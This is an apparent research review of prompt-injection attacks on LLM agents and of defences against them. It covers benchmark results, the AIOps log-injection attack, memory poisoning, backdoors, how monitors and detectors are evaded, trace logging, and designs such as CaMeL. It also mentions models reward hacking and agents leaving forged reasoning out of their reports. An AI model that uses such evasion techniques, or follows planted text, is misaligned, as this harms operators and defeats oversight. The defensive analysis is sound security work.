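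Developers decide which tests to run, which results to publish and what counts as a successful attack, and they benefit commercially from reporting a low success rate. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. It also describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. For the same reason, such tests may miss attacks that shift an agent's goal gradually.

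Developers also publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat found that Meta reports results for its guardrail software instead of for a model in a deployed product. On AgentDojo, two of Meta's guardrails together cut the attack success rate from 17.6 to 1.75 percent. A buyer can't compare that with Anthropic's browser result because the tasks, the attackers and the systems tested are all different.

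Outside scrutiny of developers' tests is growing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before release, but doesn't attribute the injection results to them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares several developers' system cards for transparency and verifiability, which can expose vague claims but doesn't retest the models.

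Gray Swan tests models independently. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker scores them on 17 measures, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives some of the results from late 2026. Over 15 different indirect injection attacks, the chance of compromise was 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude models had slightly higher rates. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, was 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

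These rates and the ones in Anthropic's card probably come from different sets of attacks. Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent in the card, and Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant still, yet the tracker ranks the Claude models behind two that score above 2 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the press reports give only a rate for reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. That rate, 0.8 percent, was the lowest in the comparison, but it doesn't measure resistance to injected text.

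Gray Swan says that it funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's tests and still came last on injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The larger worry is that so much of the evidence depends on one company. Gray Swan hosted the 2025 challenge, maintains the benchmark from the later contest, supplied the test in Anthropic's card, checked Beam and runs the tracker. If its tests miss a type of attack, such as one that unfolds over weeks, all of these results could miss it too.

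### Threats without a defence or a benchmark

Chu's April 2026 survey looked for blind spots of this kind. It sorts attacks by the time between planting the harmful content and doing the damage:

- **T1, instantaneous:** the content does its damage within the same call to the model.
- **T2, session-persistent:** it stays in the agent's context and takes effect before the session ends.
- **T3, cross-session:** it enters the agent's memory in one session and takes effect in a later one.
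- **T4, not tied to sessions:** a backdoor in a model or another component waits for its trigger, or the agent's behaviour drifts as it accumulates biased experience, with no planted content at all.

Combining these four classes with the survey's seven layers gives 28 cells. Seven of them had no defence in the literature that Chu reviewed:

| Layer | Class | Papers in the cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
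| Foundation model | T2 | 9 |
| Foundation model | T3 | 4 |
| Foundation model | T4 | 6 |
| Tool execution | T4 | 3 |
| Coordination between agents | T4 | 1 |
| Outside tools, packages and models | T3 | 1 |
| Outside tools, packages and models | T4 | 0 |

Chu writes that three of the seven cells supposedly without defences contain documented attacks, but the survey's own counts show papers in six. Those papers might include benchmarks as well as attacks, but presumably not defences. Another table in the survey lists several recommended defences against dormant backdoors in a foundation model, which is one of those seven cells.

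The exact number seven is therefore unreliable. Some empty cells were inevitable because the survey had only 15 or 18 papers on defences, depending on the count, to cover 28 cells. Its search also left out vendor advisories, reports by professional testers and talks at hacker conferences, where companies might describe defences that never appear in academic papers.

The survey also examined ten benchmarks for agent security, including AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and found that none tested T3 or T4, so they could not be used to check a developer's claim to stop slow attacks. Since then, *MemoryDojo* has tested a T3 attack by following a poisoned tool result into later sessions, and *BackdoorAgent* has tested triggers. Neither measures drift, which is difficult to test for because there is no planted text to find and an agent's behaviour may also change for good reasons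 as it learns about its job.

Chu classes planning manipulation as T2 in the reasoning and planning layer and counts that cell as defended, so it isn't on the list of empty cells. But the only defence listed there is interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings to see why it acts as it does. Chu says that current interpretability tools examine individual components and can't explain a run of many steps. A filter on tool results might still catch an injection before it reaches the planner, but not the flood disguised as load balancing.

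## What monitoring records and what it detects

An attack that gets past every filter may still show in the agent's later actions, so operators also monitor agents as they run and keep records to review later.

Usually a monitor watches an agent, but some agents, like the network agent, are themselves monitors. An attacker who corrupts such an agent's plan also keeps the people who depend on it from seeing what is happening. The telemetry an agent reads can also carry the attack, because outsiders can influence what a company's logs contain.

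### When the agent is the monitor

If the network agent classifies a traffic flood as load balancing, it sends no alert, and the engineer on duty sees the same screen as on an uneventful day. If the agent also writes the daily summary, it will describe the flood as routine. Similarly, agents tested by Illendula and colleagues usually left forged reasoning out of their reports to the user.

A company can limit the damage by keeping one alarm that doesn't pass through the agent, such as a fixed traffic threshold that pages the engineer directly. Such alarms go off too often, which is one reason to use an agent, but even a high threshold would catch a large flood. The company can also occasionally send itself a harmless test flood and check that the agent reports it. Passing this test would show that the agent is working, but not that it would detect a better-disguised attack.

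### Telemetry that carries the attack

Many IT departments now use agents to find and fix faults, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could turn such an agent against its own company. Their attacker has no access to the company's systems and can use only its public website or interface. The attack has four steps:

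1. The attacker probes the site to learn which software it runs.
2. The attacker sends faulty requests that contain a short text. The site rejects them and logs the errors, often with the text included.
3. The errors pile up until they set off an alert, which starts the agent. In the main experiments, this took more than 100 errors in a minute.
4. The agent reads the logs and finds a plausible cause for the errors, along with a fix that would make the system less secure.

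The agent is looking for a cause and a fix, and the attacker's planted text supplies both without telling the agent to abandon its job.

Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three simulated applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service), with two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes. The fixes were adding a malicious software source, returning to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times and reported that the attack succeeded in 90 percent of the 180 trials, though the 13 failures they list for the hotel service would make the overall rate 89 percent. They counted a trial as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's fix, so the experiment shows agent compromise rather than damage to a real system. Another model judged this by comparing the agent's proposal with the attacker's aim, and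 the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded less often with GPT-4.1 (84 percent) than with GPT-4o (96 percent), because the newer model more often identified the planted text as something that did not belong in a log. Both models are now old. The hotel service was the hardest target because an attacker could plant text only in web addresses, where the encoding garbled it.

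For comparison, the researchers put ten ordinary prompt injections into the same logs and tested them on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent recognised that someone was attacking the system in just over half of the runs. Resistance to familiar injections was again a poor predictor of resistance to a new kind of attack.

The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to the explanation. An engineer reviewing the proposal would have seen a false cause alongside a correct detail that outsiders don't normally know.

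Of three detectors built to spot prompt injection, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the planted texts, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15 percent. None of them flagged any harmless material. In *LlamaFirewall*, Meta's researchers report that the same version of Prompt-Guard 2 detects 97.5 percent of English-language attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Meta tested it on explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, which it had trained the detector to find. A monitor's detection rate depends on the attacks used to test it and can fall to zero when those attacks change.

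Pasquini and colleagues had more success with a defence that changes the logs before the agent reads them. Before deployment, their tool sends a unique marker string through every input on the site and looks for the marker in the telemetry. It then writes templates for the entries where the marker appears. While the agent is running, the tool replaces whatever a visitor typed with a neutral label, such as a numbered user name, and leaves the original log intact for human investigators.

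With this protection on, every repeated attack failed. It seemed to interfere little with ordinary work: an agent solved 18 of 36 test runs without the tool and 17 with it. But the agent failed every run of five of the twelve tasks without the tool, so those tasks could not have shown a drop in performance. The tool would also miss any input left out of its setup, and it does nothing against the disguised flood, which involves no planted text.

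### What a trace has to contain

Suppose an engineer learns on Friday evening that the network agent let a flood through. To find out whether someone corrupted its plan, she needs a record of:

- the original goal, in the user's words, with any limits the user set
- every version of the plan, with the time of each change
- the source of every input, including who could have written it
- every memory the agent retrieved, and the session that created it
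- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and any approval behind it
- the agent's written reasoning, where the developer can get it

With these records she might see that the morning's plan included limiting the traffic, that the afternoon's plan did not, and that the only new document the agent had read in between was a maintenance note from a folder that contractors can edit. If the system had kept only the final plan, she would see a sensible list of steps with nothing obviously missing.

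Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that most traces lack the records that matter. They focus on the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and manages its memory. They say information gets corrupted when the harness moves it from one place to another. For example, a web page enters the context, a summary of a long history drops one of the user's limits, or a memory system merges two notes and loses the record that one came from a stranger. A log of prompts and tool calls shows the state before and after such a step, but not what the step let in or lost.

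They want the harness to write a record at each of these points because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Written reasoning is an imperfect record for the same reason, but it is worth keeping because it sometimes holds evidence that appears nowhere else. For example, some of Illendula's models leaked customer data only in their written reasoning.

The records also have to be hard to alter. Shah and Kathrotia link them in a hash chain, in which each record r_k carries a fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous fingerprint:

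h_k = H(r_k, h_{k−1})

H is a function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes. If someone edits or deletes record 40, anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find that they stop matching at that point. Someone who controls the whole store could hide the change by recomputing every fingerprint, so the agent must not be able to write to the store. A company that distrusts its own administrators also needs a copy elsewhere.

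The most widely used format for such records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for describing how software runs. It represents a run as a set of spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. According to Shah and Kathrotia, its conventions for generative AI cover times, the roles of components and the identifiers of tool calls. The conventions omit how far each source can be trusted, what a summary dropped, where a memory came from and how often the agent has used an approval. A developer could add these fields to existing spans without building a new logging system.

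The records themselves are small. In Shah and Kathrotia's prototype they averaged 524 bytes, so a company with 100,000 runs a day and 50 records per run would add about 2.6 gigabytes daily. The full text of documents and tool results takes much more space, and screenshots from agents that operate a graphical interface can reach gigabytes in a long run. Companies also have to keep old sessions for as long as they keep any memory drawn from them. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a poisoned memory takes effect on day 45, an investigator can find the memory but not the document it came from.

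A complete trace can still mislead a reviewer. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that trace viewers usually show a short summary, such as "analyse data", and hide the underlying tool calls until someone expands the entry. When several agents share a job, each agent's view may show only its own calls, so nobody sees the whole sequence. They compiled their list of threats with the help of a language model and had a specialist check it, but they did not measure how often reviewers miss an attack this way.

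Most of the advice on monitoring agents is equally untested. Narajala and Narayan published a set of protective measures called SHIELD with their threat model, but they report no experiment showing how many attacks the measures would detect or stop. Nguyen and colleagues later scored SHIELD and 15 other frameworks on how many of 193 threats they address. A high score means that a framework discusses many of the threats, which helps someone writing a checklist, but it does not measure whether the advice works. The scores are also hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues report 65.3 percent overall coverage for OWASP's guidance but also state that no framework covers a majority of any category.

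### The signal each exploit should leave

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what to log for each of 14 categories of threat. It is a position paper and reports no detection tests. The table combines some of its proposals with signals that follow from the experiments on each attack.

| Exploit class | Signal it should leave | When the signal fails |
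| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan injection | A step that the goal doesn't explain, added after the agent read outside text | The added step suits the task |
| Thought injection | Text in the style of reasoning inside a document or tool result; a claimed check with no matching tool call | The forged text makes no claim that a log can disprove |
| Harmful sequence of permitted actions | Sensitive data that moves over several calls to someone who shouldn't have it | The trace doesn't show what each file contains |
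| Endless loop or wasted reasoning | Near-identical tool calls, or token use far above normal | An honest task is just as long |
| Memory poisoning | A memory that came from an outside document and shapes a later run | The original session is gone |
| Backdoor | The same odd step whenever a certain phrase or document appears | The trigger has appeared only once |
| Text planted in telemetry | Advice or explanations in a field that should hold a name or address | The field normally holds free text |
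| Accurate but misleading data | A conclusion that an independent source contradicts | No independent source exists |

Some of these signals need no judgement to detect. If the agent claims in its reasoning to have checked the new traffic, a program can search the trace for that check. To detect loops, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting steps, watching for requests that use more than 100,000 tokens, and comparing each planned tool call with earlier ones. They would also log the author of every memory write and label every answer with the memories used to produce it, so that an investigator can trace several bad answers to one entry. For telemetry, they would compare the events a system sent with those that arrived. That comparison would reveal someone altering data in transit, but not the attack on IT agents, in which the logging system accurately records what the attacker typed.

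Other proposals are harder to use. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking a model's internal activations across a conversation to detect gradual drift, but a company that uses a provider's model usually can't see them. They also treat commands in a tool's output as a strong sign of injection, but manuals, emails and maintenance notes are full of commands, so this would probably flag a lot of legitimate material. The paper doesn't cover attacks during training, and the row on backdoors describes only what a planted trigger might look like once the agent is in use.

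Most of the signals in the table come from comparing two things in the trace, such as a step with the goal or a claim with a tool call. A monitor that reads one message at a time can't make those comparisons.

### Comparing actions with the user's goal

AlignmentCheck is a monitor that reads the run as a whole. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of protective tools from Meta described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). A large language model reads the agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls as they accumulate and judges whether they still serve what the user asked for. If a travel agent begins to summarise the user's private messages, AlignmentCheck should detect the change even if no single message looks like an attack. Unlike PlanFlip's comparison planner, it doesn't write its own plan for comparison.

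On Meta's own benchmark, which has 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, AlignmentCheck detected more than 80 percent of the attacks with a false-positive rate below 4 percent. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran it on stored traces from ten models that had attempted the AgentDojo tasks, with these results:

| Protection | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
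| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck caught about 84 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded, which agrees with its result on Meta's benchmark, but its false alarm rate was more than twice as high as it was there. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7 to 43.1 percent, which the paper calls a modest loss. In this test, that share fell only when the monitor flagged a harmless run that had succeeded, so the monitor must have flagged nearly 10 percent of those runs. A company would lose the same proportion of the jobs its agent had done correctly.

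The stored traces may also make the monitor look somewhat better than it would be in use. A run counted as defended if AlignmentCheck flagged it at any point, possibly after the agent had sent the money. All the attacks were of one type, hidden text presented as an important message, and the attackers could not adapt to the monitor.

The main drawback is delay, because a large model has to read the agent's history while the agent works. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe the delay as significant, call AlignmentCheck experimental and list a faster version as future work. If the monitor rereads the whole history after every step, its token use grows with the square of the number of steps, as the agent's does.

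AlignmentCheck has little evidence of an attack when the attacker's step fits the task. Agent-E's planner, which compared stored plans with the user's request, had the same limitation. AlignmentCheck would probably miss the network agent's widened alert thresholds.

### An agent that reports its own suspicions

Checking every step with a separate model is slow. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead instructs the agent to watch for danger itself and to ask for a check only when something seems wrong. It can do this when it reads the request, when it makes or retrieves a plan, before it acts, and after it gets a result. The check first compares the suspicious material with a store of known attacks. If nothing matches closely, a language model examines the material alongside the most similar cases, and the agent then decides whether to continue.

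The researchers built their own benchmark, which has about 300 tools and includes attacks at all four stages. It also includes 153 harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a request to check the spelling of a suspicious web address. The table gives the results for the planning stage, the false-positive rate across all stages, and the average running time.

| Protection and model | Attack success, planning | False positives, planning | False positives, all stages | Seconds |
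| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, Qwen-max | 69.0% | 50.4% | 35.3% | 21.6 |
| AGrail, Qwen-max | 63.2% | 37.6% | 24.9% | 103.9 |
| Spider-Sense, Qwen-max | 20.0% | 16.7% | 10.4% | 23.4 |
| None, Claude 3.5 | 64.2% | 80.7% | 51.4% | 30.5 |
| AGrail, Claude 3.5 | 59.6% | 41.7% | 38.2% | 121.4 |
| Spider-Sense, Claude 3.5 | 17.7% | 30.2% | 19.1% | 41.7 |

AGrail, an earlier system that checks the agent at fixed points, hardly reduced attacks on planning and made runs about four to five times as long. Spider-Sense reduced these attacks far more and added much less delay. The added delay was 8.3 percent with Qwen-max, which is the figure the paper highlights, and 37 percent with Claude 3.5.

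With either model, Spider-Sense let through more attacks and raised more false alarms at the planning stage than at any other. The false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where fewer harmless requests look like attacks.

The agent that raises the alarm has also just read the attacker's text, a weakness that the benchmark may not show. If forged reasoning convinces the agent that a request is safe, it won't ask for a check. Yu and colleagues don't test forged reasoning as a separate class, and both models they tested predate newer ones that resist familiar injections. When they switched off self-reporting at the action stage alone, the attack success rate rose by 29.9 percentage points, so the protection relies heavily on the agent noticing the attack.

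### Rules that cover a whole run

A monitor can also apply fixed rules to the full sequence of actions, with no model involved. For the personnel agent that leaked a diagnosis through three permitted steps, a suitable rule would be:

share(f, outsider) → no medical text in f, or an earlier approval for f

The arrow means that whenever the agent shares a file f with an outsider, one of the two conditions on the right must hold. This rule would stop the leak, but the monitor can apply it only if the trace records where the file's text came from and whether anyone approved the sharing.

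Existing traces often lack information that a monitor needs. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed stored agent runs through a monitor. General-purpose rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so the monitor couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones and treated both as suspicious. An attacker can also forge source information if the monitor takes it from the text itself. In the same study, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

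An agent's failure to do something it should have done is harder to catch with rules, which is how the disguised flood gets through. Shah and Kathrotia cite another benchmark, on coding and terminal tasks, where neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions and off-the-shelf models detected at most 49 percent of the violations. A monitor needs a record that the plan once included limiting the traffic to notice that the network agent never did so.

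Shah and Kathrotia then tested how much better records would help. They wrote 240 artificial runs, of which 120 were harmless and 120 contained one of six faults, such as an injection with a forged source, a summary that dropped one of the user's limits, or an approval that the agent used twice. They tried to detect the faults, and to find the step where each began, using different sets of records:

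| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spans in the OpenTelemetry style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full records, with a model's help | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Knowing where each piece of text came from mattered most. Removing that information from the full records cut the share of runs in which the researchers found the right step from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Fixed rules did nearly all the detection and took well under a millisecond per record. The researchers needed a model only to spot limits that were lost when a summary reworded them.

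These results show that good records make detection possible, but they are a poor guide to how many real attacks a company would catch. The same two people chose the faults, designed the records and wrote the rules, and each fault corresponds to a field in the records. A real attacker would not choose attacks to match those fields, and none of the six faults resembles the disguised flood. The comparison with OpenTelemetry is also partly a comparison of rules, because OpenTelemetry is a format for storing information and doesn't flag anything on its own.

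### Ten attacks in 100,000 runs

Attacks are probably rare compared with honest runs, and this makes even a good monitor hard to use. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, of which 10 are attacks, and a monitor that detects 90 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It will flag 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless runs. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

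dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and π the share of runs that are attacks. Here the result is 0.9 percent, or about one real attack for every 112 alerts. If an engineer spends five minutes on each alert, it will take 84 hours to find the nine attacks, and she may well stop reading carefully before then.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 10 attacks would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would reduce the false alarms to about 100, and one alert in 12 would be real.

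The published monitors are well short of that. The table applies their results to the same 100,000 runs.

| Monitor and test | False-positive rate | False alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlignmentCheck, Meta's benchmark | below 4% | up to 4,000 |
| AlignmentCheck, AgentDojo traces | about 10% | about 9,700 |
| Spider-Sense with Qwen-max | 10.4% | about 10,400 |
| General rules on replayed runs | 29.3% | about 29,300 |
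| Full records (Shah and Kathrotia) | 0 of 120 runs | 0 to 2,500 |

The last row has a range because 120 harmless runs are too few to establish a low rate. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent would raise no false alarms in 120 harmless runs about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent would require about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, far more than any of these experiments used. The figures for Spider-Sense come from deliberately difficult cases, so it would probably raise fewer false alerts in practice.

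False-positive rates also depend on the unit being counted, because some detectors examine each message or each line of a log. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of steps and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18 percent of harmless 20-step runs. A buyer who reads "1 percent" as a rate per run would greatly underestimate the number of false alarms.

A company can reduce the number of alerts by checking each one with a second monitor. If the second monitor were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones would remain. But two language models reading the same trace are likely to make related mistakes, because both will tend to flag a run that is unusual but honest. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the load balancer's records, is less likely to repeat the first monitor's mistakes.

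The company can also concentrate on the runs that could do the most harm. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 100,000 runs change a firewall rule and that all 10 attacks are among them. The original monitor would then raise about 20 false alerts and 9 real ones, which one engineer could review in an afternoon. But a company that watched only those runs would miss the disguised flood, in which the agent doesn't change the firewall.

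## Designs that keep untrusted text out of the plan

Developers can build an agent whose planner never reads anything an outsider could have written. The protection comes from how the software passes information between its parts, so it holds even if the underlying model would follow every injected instruction it was given. A monitor, by contrast, has to recognise an attack, so it misses some attacks and stops some legitimate runs. Developers still need to test agents built this way, mainly to find out how much useful work they can do.

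### Planning before reading

Writing the plan first doesn't help if the planner has already read the attacker's text. In the notation used earlier, PlanFlip's planner computes P(g, x ⊕ ε, r), and the attacker's text ε arrives with the context x. To close that route, the developer leaves x out:

π = P(g, r)

The planner receives the user's goal, its own role and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes the steps before the agent reads any untrusted text.

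*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the result to the boss's address. An injection hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change the email's contents, because the second call sends whatever the first one returned.

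Often the planner can't fill in the address because it is in a file the agent hasn't read yet. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models for such tasks. One plans and can call tools but never sees untrusted text. The other, called the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the planner can refer to without seeing their contents.

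### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a system published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds rules about where each piece of data may go. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's email address.

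1. The planner reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and address. The interpreter stores both as variables with the same tags as the notes.
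4. The interpreter fetches the document, which gets tags of its own.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy to the recipient and the document. If the address is a trusted one and its owner may read the document, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

An attacker who has edited the notes could add an instruction to forward the whole inbox, but it would have no effect because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't call tools. A better attack is to replace Bob's address with the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design would then have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL's policy stops the email because the address isn't trusted.

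The tags show where an address came from, but not whether it is the right one. If Bob is a new contact, his real address has the same tags as a forged one, so a run with no attack also stops for approval. A user who has approved 20 such requests that day may well approve the attacker's address too. Willison reports that CaMeL's developers acknowledge this approval fatigue and the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

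### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if trusted information alone fixes a program, and the agent makes only the tool calls which that program allows. For an agent with a single planner, this amounts to:

calls(ε) ∈ paths(P(g, r)) for every ε

Here calls(ε) is the sequence of tool calls the agent makes when the attacker plants text ε, and paths(π) is the set of sequences that the program π permits. Since ε doesn't appear in P(g, r), no wording can add a sequence to the set. The attacker's text can still influence which permitted sequence the agent follows and what data goes into each call. CaMeL uses policies to deal with the data, so how well it protects against bad data depends on how good those policies are.

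The guarantee also assumes that:

- the user's request is honest
- the tool descriptions are honest
- the interpreter tracks the origin of every value correctly
- untrusted text has no other way to reach a planner

A supply-chain attacker can break the second assumption by poisoning a tool's description. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents a defence that isolates planning from such descriptions. It requires about 1.4 times the tokens and 3.7 times the running time.

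The third assumption doesn't fully hold for CaMeL's current software. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work showing that the interpreter can label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related leak in which a program takes one of two actions depending on a private note's content. The choice of action can reveal that content, although no call contains the note's text. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that the number of times a loop runs, an error message or a delay can also reveal private data.

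These are faults that programmers can look for and fix. A filter, by contrast, must recognise hostile text, which an attacker can keep rewording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises *The Attacker Moves Second* as showing that strong attackers who adapted to each defence pushed success rates against many published defences back above 90 percent. In *AutoDojo*'s own tests on GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0 percent of attacks that an optimiser had revised. Rewording can't defeat control-flow integrity, because the planner never receives the untrusted text.

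### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

AgentDojo, the benchmark most of these studies use, has 97 harmless tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. Later studies also found that it stops nearly all attacks, but they often found a much larger loss of performance. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL alongside an extension of it, and *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival system.

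| Report of CaMeL's results | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tallam and Miller, citing the original study | 67% | not given |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | not tested |
| *SecureClaw*, with adapted software | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

The 67 percent figure deserves some caution because it is second-hand and Tallam and Miller's reference list gives the wrong paper for CaMeL. The low figure comes from researchers with a competing product, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Differences in models, policies and software probably explain much of the range.

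An agent that does very little will resist most attacks. *MetaPermit* (2026), which proposes another rival to CaMeL, examines 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL was secure but failed to do the user's job. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped. CaMeL's low attack success rate in that test is therefore partly due to inactivity. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed harmless tasks on four of their five models.

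It also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did with no defence.

Fixing the plan in advance may reduce task completion less than restricting data flow does. *SPA* (2026) tests a plan-first agent with and without rules on data flow. Without the rules, the agent completed 53.0 percent of tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded, all during the same user task. With them, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0 percent of tasks. A flow rule stopped about 53 percent of its runs, typically because a sensitive tool was about to receive data from an untrusted source. Stopping four attacks doesn't seem worth a loss of 24 percentage points in task completion. The rules might be more worthwhile against attackers who knew they couldn't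 change the plan and concentrated on corrupting data instead.

### Agents that give instructions to other agents

The fourth assumption fails when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read the applicant database and the third sent messages. An injection in the database didn't affect the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

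They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool has this problem if the agents can pass tool results along freely. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels. The first carries the instruction that the receiving planner reads, which may not depend on any tool's output. The second carries everything else as variables that the planner can't see.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents per task, using 949 attacked runs for each of five models:

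| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL exploited the gap between agents. The benchmark's attacks are too weak to show any benefit for GPT-5.5, which resisted all of them without a defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general resistance, because adaptive attackers in a large study succeeded against every frontier model tested.

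On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, individual CaMeL cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models' plans apparently cover more of what the task will require, so the losses may keep shrinking as models improve.

### Six patterns and a check on the finished plan

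Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading | Change the data in those calls |
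| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The quarantined model reads, and the planner handles its answers unseen | Falsify the answers |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program | Falsify values and influence which branch runs |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Reach the model through the retrieved data |

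CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute and builds on the dual LLM pattern, so its tests are also evidence for those two designs. *SPA* provides some evidence for plan-then-execute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use ten case studies to argue for the patterns. They explain why each pattern should work but don't measure how many tasks an agent could no longer complete.

One case study shows that a short list of permitted tools may not be enough. An assistant that has committed to finding and moving files could still, after an injection, find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. Both tools are in the plan, but they are too general for the plan to limit how the agent uses them.

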